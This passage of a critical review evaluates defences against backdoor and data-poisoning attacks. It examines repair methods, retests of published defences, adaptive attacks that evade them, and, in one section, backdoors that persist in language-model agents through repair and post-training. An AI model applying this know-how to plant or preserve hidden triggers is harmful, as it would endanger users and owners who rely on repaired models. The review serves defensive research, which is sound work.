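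Xiao and colleagues come closest to checking for surviving backdoor neurons when they replace the critical neurons with randomly chosen ones. A random 60% of the neurons contains, on average, 60% of the backdoor neurons. If 50 of the 4,810 neurons in a ResNet-18 belonged to the backdoor, about 30 would stay. This version had a higher ASR and lower accuracy than the full method, so choosing neurons by their clean scores does help. But Xiao and colleagues note that sparse training on random neurons may also help the model forget the backdoor, and that using random neurons mainly makes accuracy harder to recover. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many backdoor neurons the scores kept out.

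They concede that some backdoor neurons may remain in the critical set, and argue that sparse training weakens their connections. This is plausible, but they do not measure the connections, so nobody knows how weak they are or whether they stay weak when the owner trains the model further. A low ASR right after the repair isn't enough to answer either question, because other repaired models with a low ASR have relearned their backdoors within a few epochs.

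### The size of the protected set

According to Xiao and colleagues, a critical set that is too large may keep the backdoor active, while one that is too small damages accuracy. They tested final mask coverage, the share of weights that the sparse network uses at the end of training, at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100% on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but they did not vary the critical set itself.

Lower coverage usually weakened the defence, whereas it should have helped if a larger network simply kept more of the backdoor. Both accuracy and the security effectiveness index (SEI) fell, though the SEI fell only slightly for two clean-label attacks. Part of the SEI's decline may come from accuracy alone, since the index subtracts any loss of accuracy. The exception was the blended attack, against which lower coverage improved the defence. Xiao and colleagues attribute this improvement to a smaller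 risk of reactivating the backdoor.

The results at 100% are the most informative because the sparse network then includes every weight, even those of the neurons that CL-Guard had masked earlier. If the defence still works, it can't depend on leaving these neurons out of the final model. Training must have broken or weakened the path from the trigger to the target class somewhere else. That fits the argument about weakened connections, but the backdoor neurons may still be in the model.

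TSBD provides some evidence that the ranking matters more than the number of protected neurons. Lin and colleagues removed weights from between 1% and 90% of neurons. For both BadNets and the blended attack, the final ASR stayed low and accuracy stayed high over a wide range. However, they measured both after fine-tuning, which could repair much of the damage from removing too many weights.

### How fine-tuning can restore a backdoor

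Many repairs end with fine-tuning on clean images to recover accuracy. These images contain no trigger, so fine-tuning on them can't add a new backdoor. But it may strengthen the connections of any neurons that still respond to the trigger, because those neurons are also useful for clean images.

TSBD's default settings zero 70% of the weights in the 15% of neurons that changed most, choosing the weights that changed most. The method then fine-tunes the network with the loss

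L = CE + λ · ‖∇CE‖

where ∇CE is the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lin and colleagues found larger gradients in the neurons of backdoored networks than in those of clean ones. The penalty is meant to keep these neurons from becoming so active again. The table compares it with plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

| Accuracy / ASR | After zeroing weights | After plain fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the penalty |
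|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 80.9% / 0.0% | 90.7% / 1.7% | 90.7% / 1.4% |
| Blended | 82.7% / 0.0% | 91.4% / 6.4% | 91.6% / 2.6% |
| Low-frequency | 82.4% / 0.0% | 91.5% / 5.6% | 91.2% / 2.6% |
| Invisible, different for each image | 83.1% / 0.0% | 91.1% / 7.6% | 91.6% / 1.7% |

Plain fine-tuning brought back a small part of the backdoor. The rise for BadNets may mean little, because even a thoroughly repaired network assigns about 1% of triggered images to the target class by mistake. The other three increases are too large to explain this way. With the penalty, TSBD averaged an ASR of 2.2% over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, using clean images equal to 5% of the training set.

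CL-Guard's other ablation replaces the paired networks with ordinary fine-tuning, and the ASR was again higher than with the full method. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning spreads weight from the critical neurons to the others, including backdoor neurons, whereas the paired networks add weights selectively. TSBD's results make this plausible, but the ablation measures only accuracy, ASR and SEI, so the improvement could also come from the distillation between the two networks.

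### Repaired models that relearn quickly

Min and colleagues tested how easily a backdoor returns when a repaired model sees a few poisoned images again. They fine-tuned each model for five epochs on 1,000 images, most of them clean. This set contained less than 1% as many poisoned images as the original training set, which would be fewer than 50 in the running example.

All five repair methods failed this test. The average ASR rose again by about 82 percentage points for models repaired with ANP and 85 for those repaired with FST, which resets the last layer and fine-tunes the network so that its features move away from the old ones. Models that had never had a backdoor still had a low ASR after the same training. Five epochs with so few poisoned images were therefore not enough to plant a backdoor from scratch, so the repaired models must have retained something that made relearning easy.

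Min and colleagues attribute this to the repaired weights being too close to the backdoored ones, which fits their mixing experiments. The models they fine-tuned on the real trigger with correct labels were much more robust. On CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate, the ASR of these models rose only from 1.3% to 2.2%. PAM came close, with a rise from 2.2% to 4.6%. PAM did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, where the average ASR rose from 1.6% to 7.5% and the worst case reached 14.3%. The paper's text gives an average below 4.5% on all three datasets, which the Tiny-ImageNet results contradict.

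An attacker can carry out this kind of retraining only if they can influence later training. Many owners keep training their models on new data, and they could miss a handful of poisoned images in it.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked inside repaired models directly. They selected the neurons with a high TAC in the backdoored model and compared their activity on triggered images across three models: the backdoored one (A), the repaired one (D) and a clean one (C). If S is a measure of similarity between two models' activity, the backdoor existence coefficient of a layer is

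(S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA)

The final coefficient is the average over all layers, and is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. Since S_AA is 1, if the clean model has a similarity of 0.4 to the backdoored model and a repaired model has a similarity of 0.8, the repaired model's coefficient is 0.67.

The coefficient stayed high in models whose ASR had fallen almost to zero. It was particularly high for FST, and relatively low for I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU, which train the model against harmful changes to its inputs or weights. The FST result fits with how quickly the backdoor returned in the retraining test. Resetting the last layer cuts the link to the target class but may leave the trigger detector in place, and a few poisoned images are enough to reconnect it.

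A high coefficient does not prove that a backdoor survived, because some of the similarity could come from the repaired and backdoored models' common origin. A repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, so it inherits most of its other features too. If the clean model started from different weights, its neuron at the same position in a layer may be unrelated.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for small changes to the trigger that would make it work again. On CIFAR-10, they succeeded for 94% of triggered images in repaired models, but also for 85% in models that had never been poisoned. Small optimised distortions can fool any image classifier, so most of the 94% is not evidence of a surviving backdoor. The difference was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, at 71% against 40%.

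Min and colleagues ran a similar search but penalised changes that also fooled a thoroughly repaired model. The ASR of the ordinary repaired models still rose by 66 percentage points on average, while the ASR of clean models stayed low. This is much stronger evidence that part of the original backdoor survived.

### Backdoors that follow useful directions

Removing individual neurons is of limited use when the backdoor shares the network's normal features. To tell ships from trucks, a classifier needs a direction in its internal layers along which the two classes differ. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) built backdoors by changing a model's weights to strengthen existing directions of this kind, without poisoned training data. Suppressing such a direction to repair the model also makes it harder for the model to tell the two classes apart.

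They tested 16 combinations of model, dataset and class pair, and stopped each defence before it reduced clean accuracy by more than 5%. The average ASR, calculated from the individual results, was 93% before any defence. It was 88% after pruning, 82% after limiting the size of the weights, and 83% after adding random noise to them. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that the model can be made to predict with unusually small changes to the input, missed the backdoor in all 16 cases.

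These averages overstate the backdoor's effect, because the same triggered images also fooled the clean models 53% of the time. In one test, they fooled the clean model 91% of the time and the backdoored one 95%. Other cases show a clearer effect from the backdoor. With one type of blood cell, the clean model never made the attacker's chosen mistake, the backdoored model made it 89% of the time, and pruning lowered this only to 75%.

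The backdoors also sometimes reduced accuracy. In one test, it fell from 93% to 84%, which an owner with a reliable figure for comparison would notice. Eggen and colleagues limited fine-tuning to five epochs and acknowledge that enough fine-tuning would remove the backdoor, since it eventually amounts to retraining the model. The results are therefore strongest as evidence against quick repairs that must preserve accuracy.

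### Persistence in language-model agents

Language-model agents use tools such as email and file systems, so a surviving backdoor can make them delete files or send money. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a repair for a defender who doesn't know the original trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the original backdoor disappears as well.

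The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The triggers included a city, a range of internet addresses, a language and a formal style of writing. In 15 of 115 runs, the defensive backdoor did not take hold. In the other 100, fine-tuning on it had the following effects on the original backdoor, before any unlearning:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the agent recognised the old trigger but no longer took the old action | 19 |
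| Partly preserved | 10 |
| Persistent | 15 |

In eight of the rerouted cases, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time. A defender who plants a backdoor should therefore give it a harmless action. The original backdoor never persisted when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, but a defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't match its type on purpose.

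Unlearning the defensive backdoor removed most of the surviving backdoors. The original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the training examples showed the agent ignoring the known trigger, and in 14 of 18 when they showed it announcing the trigger and refusing the harmful action. These runs included a disproportionate number of original backdoors that had not persisted, so the rates may overstate the effect of unlearning. After refusal training, the agent still recognized the known trigger 100% of the time in the three models where Huang and colleagues checked, so a model can keep recognizing a trigger after it stops taking the malicious action.

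Backdoors were harder to remove when an attacker had planted two to four in one model. The defensive fine-tune succeeded in only 28 of 78 such cases.

An initial ASR of 100% did not reliably predict whether a backdoor would survive. Huang and colleagues took five persistent backdoors and planted them again with example conversations from a different language model. The initial ASR was still 100%, but the defensive fine-tune now erased four of the five. The form of the poisoned examples seems to have mattered, though five cases are too few to establish a rule.

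In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to a backdoor when nobody deliberately repairs the model. They fine-tuned three backdoored coding agents on ordinary programming tasks and then trained them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful solutions.

| Model size | ASR at the start | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
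|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Reinforcement learning had little effect on the remaining backdoor. When the trigger was near the start of the task, the attack success rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but each figure comes from 100 tests, so chance could explain the difference.

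Their analysis of fine-tuning gives a general account of survival. Let B be the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's answer as the label, so that a low B means a strong backdoor. After one small step of ordinary training,

B(after) ≈ B(before) − η · (g · h)

where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the ordinary task and h is the gradient of B. If g and h point in similar directions, g · h is positive and ordinary training strengthens the backdoor. If they conflict, it weakens the backdoor. Models with a stronger backdoor at the start or more compatible gradients had a higher ASR after fine-tuning.

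This may explain why the initial ASR predicts so little, since two backdoors can both have an ASR of 100% while one has a much lower loss. It also suggests why a backdoor that uses the model's normal features might last, because training that preserves those features is less likely to remove it.

### Checks a defender can run

**Look for a class that is too easy to reach.** The method of Iwahana and colleagues needs only the model and a few clean images. Let x̂ be the activity of the last hidden layer for a clean image, and wₖ the output weights of class k. For each class, the method finds the shortest shift s that would move every clean image into that class:

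minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (wₖ − wⱼ) · (x̂ + s) ≥ 0 for every image and every other class j

The formula omits a constant for each class that the full condition includes. Suppose there are only two classes, whose weight vectors differ by a vector of length 2. If the score for "aeroplane" trails by 6 on the most distant image, the shortest shift has length 3. If a backdoor has moved the boundary so that the score trails by only 2, a shift of length 1 is enough. An unusually short shift for one class is a warning sign. On CIFAR-10, the shift for the target class closely matched the TAC of the last hidden layer.

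A defender can repeat this check after a repair. It may miss a backdoor that affects pictures from only one class, because the shift has to work for pictures from every class. It may also miss a trigger detector in an earlier layer if the repair has cut the detector's path to the last layer. A little retraining can restore this kind of dormant backdoor.

**Comparing weight changes under clean unlearning** also needs only clean images. If the same few neurons stand out before and after the repair, the repair may have left them largely unchanged. But neurons that matter for the clean task also change during clean unlearning, so a defender needs clean models of the same type to know which changes are normal. Backdoors that strengthen useful directions may not stand out.

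If a defender has the dataset and a filter has flagged some images as suspected poison, fine-tuning a copy of the repaired model on a few of them, with their original labels, reproduces the test by Min and colleagues. The defender should also fine-tune a copy of a model known to be clean in the same way, because a rise in attack success rate (ASR) means little without that comparison, and should delete both copies afterwards. The test covers only the triggers in the flagged images, so it is uninformative if the filter flagged the wrong ones.

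One check is to search for small changes that cause the same mistake. This doesn't require the original trigger, but it can raise false alarms because the search also succeeds on many clean models. It can also miss real backdoors, as Neural Cleanse did in tests by Eggen and colleagues.

**The defender can plant a known backdoor before the repair.** Knowing its trigger lets the defender measure the ASR, the TAC and the effect of retraining directly. If the known backdoor disappears, that is encouraging but doesn't prove that any others are gone. When Huang and colleagues removed one of several backdoors from an agent by targeting it directly, the ASR of the others fell below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. In one of the other eight cases, another backdoor still worked every time.

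The number of test inputs also matters. If a surviving backdoor works on 2% of triggered inputs, 100 independent tests have a 13% chance of missing it, while 500 would almost certainly find it.

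## Testing the defence, including against an attacker who knows it

Developers usually test a defence on small images, against well-known attacks, and with settings they already know to work. An owner may have larger images, a different type of network, and an attacker who has read the paper. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, so a defender can drop a defence that fails an early test.

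| Test | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| 1. Train without the defence, on poisoned and on clean data | The attack doesn't work anyway, or its trigger also fools a clean model |
| 2. Run the defence on unpoisoned data | Accuracy falls although there was nothing to remove |
| 3. Vary the poisoning rate | The backdoor survives at low rates, or accuracy falls at high ones |
| 4. Vary the trigger and the target class | A low average ASR hides one attack that still works |
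| 5. Use a larger dataset | Accuracy collapses |
| 6. Use other architectures | The defence works on only one family of networks |
| 7. Measure the running time | The defence costs more than the owner can spend, or never finishes |
| 8. Attack the defence with knowledge of how it works | The ASR rises well above its level in a clean model |

### What published tests cover

Abad and colleagues took their 183 papers almost entirely from nine AI and security conferences held between 2018 and 2025. Most of the defences were tested on three datasets and against one to five attacks. The most common attacks were BadNets and the blended attack, and all of the top five dated from 2021 or earlier.

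The review gives two versions of its best-known figure. According to the introduction, researchers tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but according to the conclusion, they tested 73% only on these two datasets. The first version is more plausible, because the second excludes any defence also tested on another dataset. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, the full ImageNet benchmark with 1,000 classes and over a million images.

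About 58% of the papers the review counted considered an attacker who knows the defence (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). This contradicts the claim in the review's introduction that researchers almost never run such tests. However, the count does not measure how strong the attacks were, and a defence can easily survive a weak adaptive attack.

Around 80% of the papers come with source code. This helps other researchers check the results, but an attacker can often download the defence too and practise against it.

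### Baselines and unpoisoned data

A low ASR after a defence is evidence that the defence worked only if the attack succeeds without it. In the tests by Abad and colleagues, Narcissus and AdvDoor, which uses an optimised distortion as its trigger, never exceeded an ASR of 6% on undefended MNIST models or 2% on undefended ImageNet-1K models. Including them in an average would have made every defence look more effective.

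*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* reports a similar case. Combat, a clean-label attack that generates a trigger for each image, had an ASR below 32% at its published strength. Guo and colleagues made the trigger much stronger, which raised the ASR to 92%, and PGRL then lowered it to practically zero. This is a fair test of whether PGRL can stop a working attack, but it is weaker evidence about subtle triggers, because a stronger trigger may also be easier to detect.

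An attack can also damage the model so much that its owner would notice. Abad and colleagues measured 72.4% accuracy for a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-100 after training on clean data, and 51.7% after the WaNet attack, which had an ASR of only 34%. A defence that raises accuracy in such a case may just be undoing the attack's side effects.

The second baseline is a model trained on clean data and tested with the same trigger. For the three main attacks in the PGRL study, such models had ASRs of 1%, 3% and 6%. No defence that works on the training data can be expected to do much better, and one that leaves an ASR of 6% for the third attack has probably removed the whole backdoor.

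On unpoisoned data, a defence should be compared with ordinary training. Losing a point or two of accuracy may be acceptable in return for protection, but a defender who applies the defence to every dataset accepts that loss each time, and most datasets are probably clean. Abad and colleagues found that most papers do not discuss the case of unpoisoned data, although more have done so in recent years.

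### Poisoning rates, triggers and target classes

A defence can fail at low poisoning rates, where many filters miss the poison. It can also fail at high rates, because there is less clean data to learn from and a filter that discards a fixed share of the data may leave a lot of poison behind. The most common rates in the reviewed papers were 1% and 5%. Abad and colleagues added 0.5% and 20% to cover rates that few papers test.

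Xiao and colleagues tested CL-Guard in four scenarios at rates of 1%, 5%, 25% and 50%, and compared its security effectiveness index, averaged over those rates, with that of the best other defence. CL-Guard was ahead by 0.08%, 2.88% and 19.52% in three scenarios and behind by 1.89% in the fourth, so it was roughly level with its best rival in two of the four. Averaging can hide a failure at a single rate, and these averages don't show how CL-Guard did at 1% alone.

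Testing against more attacks helps little if they are all hidden in the same way. The warping in WaNet is hard for a person to see, but the poisoned images stand out inside the network. Adaptive-Blend's trigger is easier to see, but its poisoned images stand out less inside the network. Abad and colleagues recommend choosing attacks that are hidden in different places, and found only nine papers that measured how well the attacks were hidden.

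A defence that stops a difficult attack can still fail against a simple one. Incompatibility clustering, which filters the data before training, left BadNets with an attack success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100.

The choice of target class can also affect the results, because some classes are easier to confuse with others. Zhao and Wressnegger repeated their HARVEY tests with each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target and found only slight differences. Guo and colleagues tried PGRL on speech recordings with an ultrasonic pulse as the trigger, and it lowered the ASR from 100% to 1%. PGRL did equally well against Lotus, an attack whose backdoor responds only to pictures from one source class.

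### Larger datasets, other networks and running time

CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and belong to ten very different classes. In a larger dataset, some clean classes are hard to tell apart and some images are hard to learn, so signals such as low loss may no longer separate clean images from poisoned ones. PGRL still worked in a test on 540,000 ImageNet images, where it lowered the ASR from 97% to 1%. Accuracy was 66%, compared with 67% for undefended training, and training took 17.1 hours instead of 15.6.

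Most of the reviewed papers used a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network. Convolutional networks detect local patterns and combine them layer by layer, whereas a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and can relate distant patches from the first layer on. A defence that depends on the channels of a convolutional network may not work on a transformer. On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues found that the ASR after the Trap and Replace defence was about 7% with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but about 51% with the transformer ViT-B/16.

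PGRL kept the ASR at 1% on the same transformer, but the network was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The undefended model reached only 75% accuracy because a transformer needs more data than CIFAR-10 provides. People who deploy transformers usually start from one pretrained on a large dataset, so the result may not apply to them.

Only about 5% of the reviewed papers report running time, and their comparisons can depend heavily on what the researchers count as ordinary training. Zhao and Wressnegger found that DBD took 37 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10, while Guo and colleagues found that it took 2.4 times as long. Both ran DBD's self-supervised stage for 1,000 epochs on a ResNet-18, but ordinary training took 0.52 hours in the first study and 3.8 hours in the second, so the baselines differed. A useful report therefore gives the hours, hardware and number of epochs as well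 as the ratio.

A defence can be impractical because it needs too much time or memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, DBD took 114 hours, compared with 3.2 hours for ordinary training and 5.7 for HARVEY. In the tests by Abad and colleagues, three defences did not finish within ten hours in some settings, and some runs failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

### Retests of 16 defences

Abad and colleagues then ran their own tests on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with four architectures and five attacks. They list 16 defences, although they sometimes give the number as 15. The 2,798 runs in the final count took more than 170 days of computing time.

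Abad and colleagues used the default settings from each defence's code. This is realistic in that a defender who doesn't know the attack has little basis for choosing others. But defaults usually come from experiments on CIFAR-10, and a competent defender would at least adjust the learning rate for a much larger dataset. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defences.

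The table gives average clean accuracy and ASR for four methods from earlier sections. For comparison, undefended models trained on clean data averaged 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on ImageNet-1K across the four architectures.

| Poisoning rate | 0% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| NAD | 68.3% / 0.6% | 65.1% / 32.0% | 64.5% / 33.2% | 61.8% / 20.5% | 62.1% / 25.0% |
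| CBD | 44.1% / 0.4% | 48.0% / 30.4% | 59.9% / 46.0% | 46.4% / 13.2% | 40.6% / 37.8% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6% / 0.4% | 12.6% / 8.3% | 12.3% / 22.7% | 12.2% / 47.5% | 9.1% / 68.3% |
| **ImageNet-1K** | | | | | |
| NAD | 0.1% / 50.0% | 0.1% / 42.9% | 0.1% / 50.0% | 0.1% / 50.0% | 0.1% / 50.0% |
| *Anti-Backdoor Learning* | 69.7% / 0.1% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 33.3% | 0.1% / 100.0% |
| CBD | 31.2% / 0.1% | 32.3% / 20.2% | 32.7% / 27.8% | 30.5% / 58.9% | 30.0% / 1.3% |
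| Meta-Sift | 70.9% / 0.1% | 71.0% / 0.1% | 70.8% / 0.2% | 71.1% / 0.5% | 70.8% / 1.4% |

NAD was among the best defences on MNIST and CIFAR-100, though it lowered accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 by almost 12 points. On ImageNet-1K it made the model unusable. CBD reduced the model's accuracy by more than a third on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 and by more than half on ImageNet-1K.

NAD's average ASR on CIFAR-100 oddly falls when the poisoning rate rises from 1% to 5%, probably because the two averages cover different attacks. Abad and colleagues could not test Narcissus above 1%, because it is a clean-label attack and each CIFAR-100 class is only 1% of the data. NAD did well against simple triggers and badly against Narcissus, so leaving Narcissus out lowers its average ASR.

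*Anti-Backdoor Learning* kept full accuracy on CIFAR-100 without poison, but its accuracy fell to 64.0% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 17.9% at 20%. On ImageNet-1K, accuracy fell from 69.7% without poison to 0.2% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. These drops are hard to explain because the method isolates and unlearns a fixed share of the images whether or not any are poisoned, so it should reduce accuracy by a similar amount on clean data. Perhaps the unlearning did not run on the clean data, since the accuracy there is about the same as without a defence.

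Meta-Sift's results are the strangest, with near-perfect scores on ImageNet-1K, the hardest dataset, and very poor ones on CIFAR-100. Abad and colleagues conclude that it is the only defence that scales to ImageNet-1K. Another possible explanation is that the ImageNet models were pretrained. Many ImageNet runs were limited to ten hours, which is little time to train four architectures from scratch on over a million images. A pretrained model would stay accurate after further training on a small clean subset, whereas a CIFAR-100 model trained from scratch on one would not. If the ImageNet models were pretrained, the result shows that Meta-Sift found a clean subset, but not that the subset is large enough to train a model from scratch.

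The researchers also repeated one test ten times, using BadNets at a 0.5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100. Accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the ASR varied a lot for more than half. A difference of a few points between two defences therefore means little when each figure comes from a single run.

### A low attack success rate in a broken model

With 1,000 classes of equal size, a model that gives every image the same label is right 0.1% of the time, which is NAD's accuracy on ImageNet-1K. The trigger does not affect such a model's ASR, which is 100% if that label is the attacker's target class and 0% otherwise.

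The averages in the table suggest that this is what happened. If half of the broken models always predicted the target class, the average ASR would be 50.0%, and if three in seven did, it would be 42.9%. NAD's ASR was also 50.0% when no data was poisoned, so these models can't have been responding to a backdoor. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* had an ASR of 0.0% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but its accuracy was 0.1%, so the low ASR reflects a broken model and isn't evidence of a successful defence.

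A less complete collapse is harder to spot. AIBD, another defence in the retests, had an ASR of 0.1% on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 1%, but its accuracy was 2.9%. The ASR was low because the model could no longer reliably link any image to a class, including images with the trigger to the target class.

Many papers don't provide the information needed to notice this. Abad and colleagues found that papers reported an ASR for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences, but a clean accuracy for only about 48% and 39%. Some of those defences only detect backdoors and don't change the model, so a missing clean accuracy is not always an omission.

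Combined scores can also mislead. Abad and colleagues measure how well a defence carries over to other datasets by calculating its ASR on each dataset under the same settings and taking the average distance from the mean. If the ASRs are 10%, 20% and 60%, the mean is 30%, the distances are 20, 10 and 30 points, and the score is 20. A low score is meant to indicate a consistent defence, but a model that never recognises anything can also have a consistent ASR. Only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB came close to zero, and on ImageNet-1K, Trap and Replace had an accuracy of 12% to 15%, I-BAU had 1% to 2%, and PDB failed completely.

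The simplest safeguard is to report every ASR with clean accuracy and the share of triggered images that the model still classifies correctly, because a model that predicts the same class for every image scores poorly on both accuracy measures.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker controls

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. An attack's name doesn't show whether it is adaptive in this sense. The input-aware attack adapts to the image, not to a defence, and Adaptive-Blend is adaptive against filters that look for clusters but not necessarily against others. Abad and colleagues recommend always testing against an adaptive attacker, but none of the five attacks they used was aimed at a particular defence in their list.

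The attacker may know the defence's algorithm, the architecture, the training data and the trusted clean images. Assuming that the attacker knows the algorithm is usually safest, since much of the code is public. Many datasets and architectures are public too. The trusted images and the random choices made during training are easier to keep secret.

How much an attacker controls is separate from how much they know about the defence. An attacker who can only alter the data has to create a backdoor that survives whatever training the defender chooses. An attacker who supplies the finished model can also choose the loss, test the model against the defence and change individual weights. Tests of a filter should normally assume an attacker who can only alter the data, because the defender does the training, but tests of a repair method have to include one who supplies the model, because the defender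 received it from somebody else.

The term "white-box" can blur this distinction. Abad and colleagues use it to mean full access to the model, the training process and the data, while Guo and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows everything about the defence but can change only the data.

A trigger designed against the defence should also be tested on the usual baselines, an undefended model trained on the poisoned data and a clean model. Without that comparison, a tester can't tell how much of the attack success rate depends on the poison.

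| | Attacker's knowledge | Attacker's control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD | Defence, data, architecture | Training data | Attack failed |
| HARVEY | Defence | Training data | ASR of at most 2.57% |
| PGRL | Defence, data, architecture | Training data | ASR of 66%, but 64% without poison |
| CL-Guard | No adaptive test in the conference paper | Whole training process, by assumption | – |

### ASD and HARVEY: tests of the wrong weakness

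ASD's last stage rejects images whose loss drops sharply when a temporary copy of the model trains on them. The ASD paper therefore tests a trigger designed to keep that drop small. The attack worked against an undefended model but failed against ASD. The attacker had to design the trigger on their own network, and it may not have had the same effect on the network ASD was training.

An attacker who understands ASD doesn't need a special trigger, since a plain corner pattern evaded the defence at a poisoning rate of 0.3%.

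HARVEY's adaptive test has a similar limitation. HARVEY trains a reference network on whatever is easiest to learn, so Zhao and Wressnegger had the attacker replace some of the clean images in the dataset with a decoy, many copies of a single clean picture of an aeroplane. A network quickly learns to recognise a repeated picture, so the reference network might mostly learn the copies and miss the poison.

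They combined the decoy with each of their six usual attacks on CIFAR-10, once with "aeroplane" as the target class and once with "automobile". HARVEY still found almost all the poison. The worst case was WaNet with "aeroplane" as the target, where 0.51% of the remaining data was poisoned and the ASR was 2.57%. In the other 11 cases, the ASR was at most 1.12%.

The decoy lowered HARVEY's average accuracy on the six attacks from 93.5% to 91.3% when the copies belonged to the target class, and to 89.6% when they did not. Part of this loss must come from the genuine images that the copies replaced. Zhao and Wressnegger do not report the accuracy of an undefended model trained on the same data, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss came instead from clean images that HARVEY discarded by mistake.

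The decoy makes some clean images easier to learn but leaves the poisoned ones as easy as before. HARVEY treats any sample as suspect if the reference network fits its label, so it can flag both the copies and the poison. A more serious attack would make the poison harder to learn, as cover samples do. Adaptive-Blend got past HARVEY in the later retest, although Qi and colleagues had designed it years earlier against other defences.

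Both tests therefore overstate how well the defences resist an informed attacker. The developers looked for a clever way around the mechanism they had built, but an attacker could succeed just by violating the assumption that a network learns the poison quickly. Before designing a new attack, a tester could list the defence's assumptions and check which existing attacks break each one.

### PGRL: a backdoor or an adversarial example?

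Guo and colleagues started from such a list. PGRL's pseudo-label check misses clean-label poison, and its weights miss poisoned images whose features are close to those of clean ones. An attack with both properties should therefore pass both checks.

Their first attempt combined a clean-label attack with cover samples. It failed even without a defence. The ASR of the clean-label attack was 69% at a poisoning rate of 0.3% and 99% at 5%, but adding the cover samples reduced it to 2% at both rates. This suggests that evading both checks makes an attack less effective, though this test covers only one way of combining clean labels with cover samples.

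In the second attempt, the attacker knows PGRL, the training data and the architecture. The attacker trains a generator to produce the trigger, and repeatedly runs PGRL to test how well the trigger works. The attacker aims to keep poisoned images close to clean ones inside the network while still making the network assign triggered images to the target class. The final attack poisoned 5% of the data.

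| Accuracy / ASR | Trained on clean data | Trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93% / 63% | 92% / 71% |
| PGRL | 92% / 64% | 92% / 66% |

Guo and colleagues concede that the attack gets past PGRL, and add that it behaves more like an adversarial example, an input with a small distortion that fools a network without any tampering during training. The left column supports this, because the trigger worked on 63% of images even in a model trained without poison. The attacker therefore had little need to poison the dataset. Poisoning raised the ASR by eight percentage points in the undefended model and by two with PGRL. Each case has only one figure, so even the eight-point rise may be partly due to chance.

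The reply is therefore right about the cause. A defence that cleans the training data can't remove a weakness also found in models trained on clean data, so it would be unfair to count most of the 66% against PGRL. An owner who worries about such triggers needs a different protection, such as training the model to resist distorted inputs or checking inputs after deployment.

This doesn't show that PGRL withstands an adaptive backdoor attack. The generator could use any trigger that moved images into the target class, and an obvious solution is one that works on every model. With such a trigger, there would be little need for a backdoor that PGRL would miss. A more informative test would penalise triggers that also fool clean models, as Min and colleagues did when they searched for backdoors in repaired models. Any remaining success would then have to come from the poison. Until somebody runs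 that test, we don't know how well PGRL resists an informed attacker.

Guo and colleagues also point out that full knowledge of the defence is a very strong assumption, and that they designed PGRL for attackers without that knowledge. This is a reasonable limit on their claim, but it is less reassuring for a defender who uses public data, a standard architecture and published code. The attacker then has almost everything except the 100 trusted images, and may be able to substitute similar ones.

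Despite these problems, the PGRL test is the most useful of the three because it includes all four combinations of clean and poisoned data with and without the defence. Readers would have concluded that PGRL had failed to stop a backdoor if the paper had given only the 66%, and might have concluded that an informed attacker posed no threat if it had given only the small difference between 64% and 66%.

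### CL-Guard's claim to resist adaptive attacks

Xiao and colleagues write that CL-Guard "demonstrates strong generalization to both clean-label and adaptive attacks". For clean-label attacks, they cite an average security effectiveness index of 92.88% against SIG. For adaptive attacks, they argue that an attacker has nothing to adapt to, because CL-Guard selects neurons by their contribution to predictions on clean images and makes no assumption about the trigger.

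None of the 11 attacks in the conference paper was designed against this selection. The attack that Xiao and colleagues call "Dynamic" is the input-aware attack, which they did not aim at CL-Guard.

The argument also doesn't account for the attacker's control over training. Xiao and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the model and then hands it over. The attacker can therefore influence which neurons respond to clean images, and so the scores that CL-Guard calculates from those responses. Even if CL-Guard doesn't depend on the form of the trigger, it can still depend on where the backdoor is in the network.

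The attack in the *Fine-Pruning* study already exploits this by making the clean task and the backdoor share neurons. Xiao and colleagues cite that study when they discuss adaptive attacks and use its defence as a baseline, but they do not report testing their own defence against its attack, although that would have been the natural place to start.

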